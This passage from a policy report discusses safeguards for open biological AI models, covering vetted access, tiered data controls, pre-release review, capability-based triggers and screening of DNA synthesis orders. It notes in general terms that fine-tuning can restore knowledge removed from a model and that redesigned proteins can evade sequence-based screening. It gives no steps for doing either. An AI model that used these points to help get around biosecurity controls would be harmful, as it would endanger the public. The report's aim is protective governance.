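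The survey may have missed some safeguards because an AI system extracted most of the information from published papers. Epoch AI checked by hand every safeguard the system found, but couldn't check for those it overlooked. Many biological models design drugs or predict the shapes of harmless proteins and need no safeguard, so the low percentages don't mean that 98% are dangerous. A better measure would cover only risky models. The Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and more than 60% of those were fully open.

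Universities built most of the models in Epoch AI's survey. About one in five was a fine-tuned version of an existing model, and 58 of these were based on ESM-2, a family of protein models. Leaving knowledge out of a few popular base models as a precaution could therefore affect many later models, at least until somebody trains it back in.

### Policy options

The main proposals differ in what they control, and they place very different burdens on research.

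| Option | Main cost to research | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access for vetted users | Applications, less freedom to alter models | A few developers restrict access voluntarily |
| Tiers of control over sensitive data | Slower work on vaccines and dangerous viruses | Proposed, while some developers exclude data voluntarily |
| Review by funders or journals | Delay before release | Rare, mostly by the developers themselves |
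| Triggers based on capability | Designing and running tests | Tests exist, but the AI laws described so far don't use them for specialised biological models |
| Screening of DNA orders | Checks on customers and orders | Largely voluntary in the United States, with a bill proposed |

#### Access for vetted users

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that developers set out in advance who may use a model, how they may use it, and what evidence would change those permissions. The proposal was written for large AI companies, but it suits biological models too. The public might use a genome model through a website that blocks certain viruses, while approved laboratories could fine-tune it on the developer's servers. The web server for AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, already blocks some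 viral proteins.

Limiting access to vetted users through a website would make a model less useful to scientists. One group compressed Evo 2 into a much smaller model for studying how DNA folds inside cells, which cut the time and memory needed by a factor of 500. Compressing the model this way would be difficult through a website. A university would also have to check applicants and keep the service running for years after the grant ended. For most biological models, these drawbacks outweigh the benefits, so vetting makes sense only for the few that could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

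#### Tiers of control over data

Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and elsewhere have proposed sorting biological data into levels, similar to the biosafety levels used for laboratories. Most data would stay open, and scientists would need approval only for the most sensitive kinds, such as measurements of how mutations make a dangerous virus spread more easily.

Controlling access to data addresses the weakness that Black and Wei found, since an attacker can't restore a model's knowledge without suitable data. Many scientists already apply for access to human genetic data, which is restricted to protect privacy. But controls work best on unpublished data, because copies of older data are already widespread. Controls could also slow urgent work in an epidemic. Black and colleagues acknowledge that limiting what models can do with viruses may hold back vaccine design.

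Controls on data could also make models harder to assess. *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) points out that outsiders can't easily judge a model's capabilities when its training data is private or belongs to a state. An approved laboratory that trained a model on restricted data would therefore need a further check before publishing the weights.

#### Review before release

The same article proposes governing the "embargo window", the period before a new biological model spreads. Its proposed evaluations would consider what the model could do after training on additional biological data. This is the right question for an open model, but the developers' published checks on Evo 2 did not answer it.

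Funders are better placed than journals to require risk assessments. Evo 2's weights had been public for about a year when Nature published the paper, so reviewers could not have stopped the model from spreading. A funder could require a short assessment before training and another before release. Journals could support this by rejecting papers on models whose developers skipped the assessments, which might influence the next project even if it came too late for the current one.

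Some academics already assess the risks of their own models. *Protein Set Transformer* judges its model of viral proteins to be low-risk, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. That is a sensible argument about the released model, but an independent reviewer might also have asked whether somebody could easily add more human viruses to the training data.

#### Triggers based on capability

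Epoch AI argues that the amount and quality of data limit biological models more than compute does. The comparison with the specialised immune-escape tool also suggests that a large model isn't necessarily the most capable at a dangerous task. A rule based on what a model can do would be more accurate than the 2023 compute threshold.

Black and colleagues call for "rule-out" evaluations, which would show with enough confidence that a particular harm is absent or acceptably unlikely. Ordinary tests may not be good enough for this because an attacker, unlike a drug developer, may need only one success among many failures. A model with a poor average score could therefore still be dangerous. Wei and colleagues have published a set of tests covering the prediction of viral DNA, the effects of mutations and the severity of infection. However, there is no agreed way to translate any test score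 into real risk.

Testing more than a thousand models in this way would waste a lot of researchers' time. A regulator could start with a few questions, such as whether the model generates whole genomes or was trained on data from dangerous human viruses. Only models with worrying answers would need the full tests, which should include training the model further if the developer plans to publish the weights.

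#### Screening of DNA orders

Anyone who wants to turn a digital design into a virus needs physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialised companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This control doesn't depend on whether the design came from an open model, a fine-tuned one or no model, so it still works after a model's weights have been released and can't be recalled.

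Nucleic acid synthesis screening also has unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports on an open letter asking Congress to make screening a legal requirement. The signatories include the protein designer and Nobel laureate David Baker and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The proposed Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 would require sellers to screen customers and orders and to keep records. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) finds support for screening in both parties and in the industry, and describes similar efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand.

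Honest researchers mostly face some paperwork and an occasional delay. The harder problem is coverage, since a buyer turned away by one company can try another that doesn't screen. US law can't directly bind a foreign seller that has no American customers, but Hopkins expects that many foreign sellers would adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

AI also makes the screening harder, because protein design models can produce versions of a dangerous protein that look unlike the original to software that compares sequences. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four recently updated screening programs on redesigned proteins of concern split into short pieces. Two of the programs reliably detected pieces as short as 50 DNA letters, which is better than the standard in the US government's screening framework. The other two improved after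 an upgrade. Horvitz still considers it urgent to find methods that don't depend on comparing sequences.

Google DeepMind has developed a possible additional safeguard, a watermark for AI-designed proteins that doesn't impair their function. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the watermark as a way to give DNA companies more confidence in what they ship. A watermark is most useful when the developer runs the model, because someone who has downloaded the weights may be able to generate proteins without it. DNA companies would therefore still have to screen unmarked orders as carefully as before.
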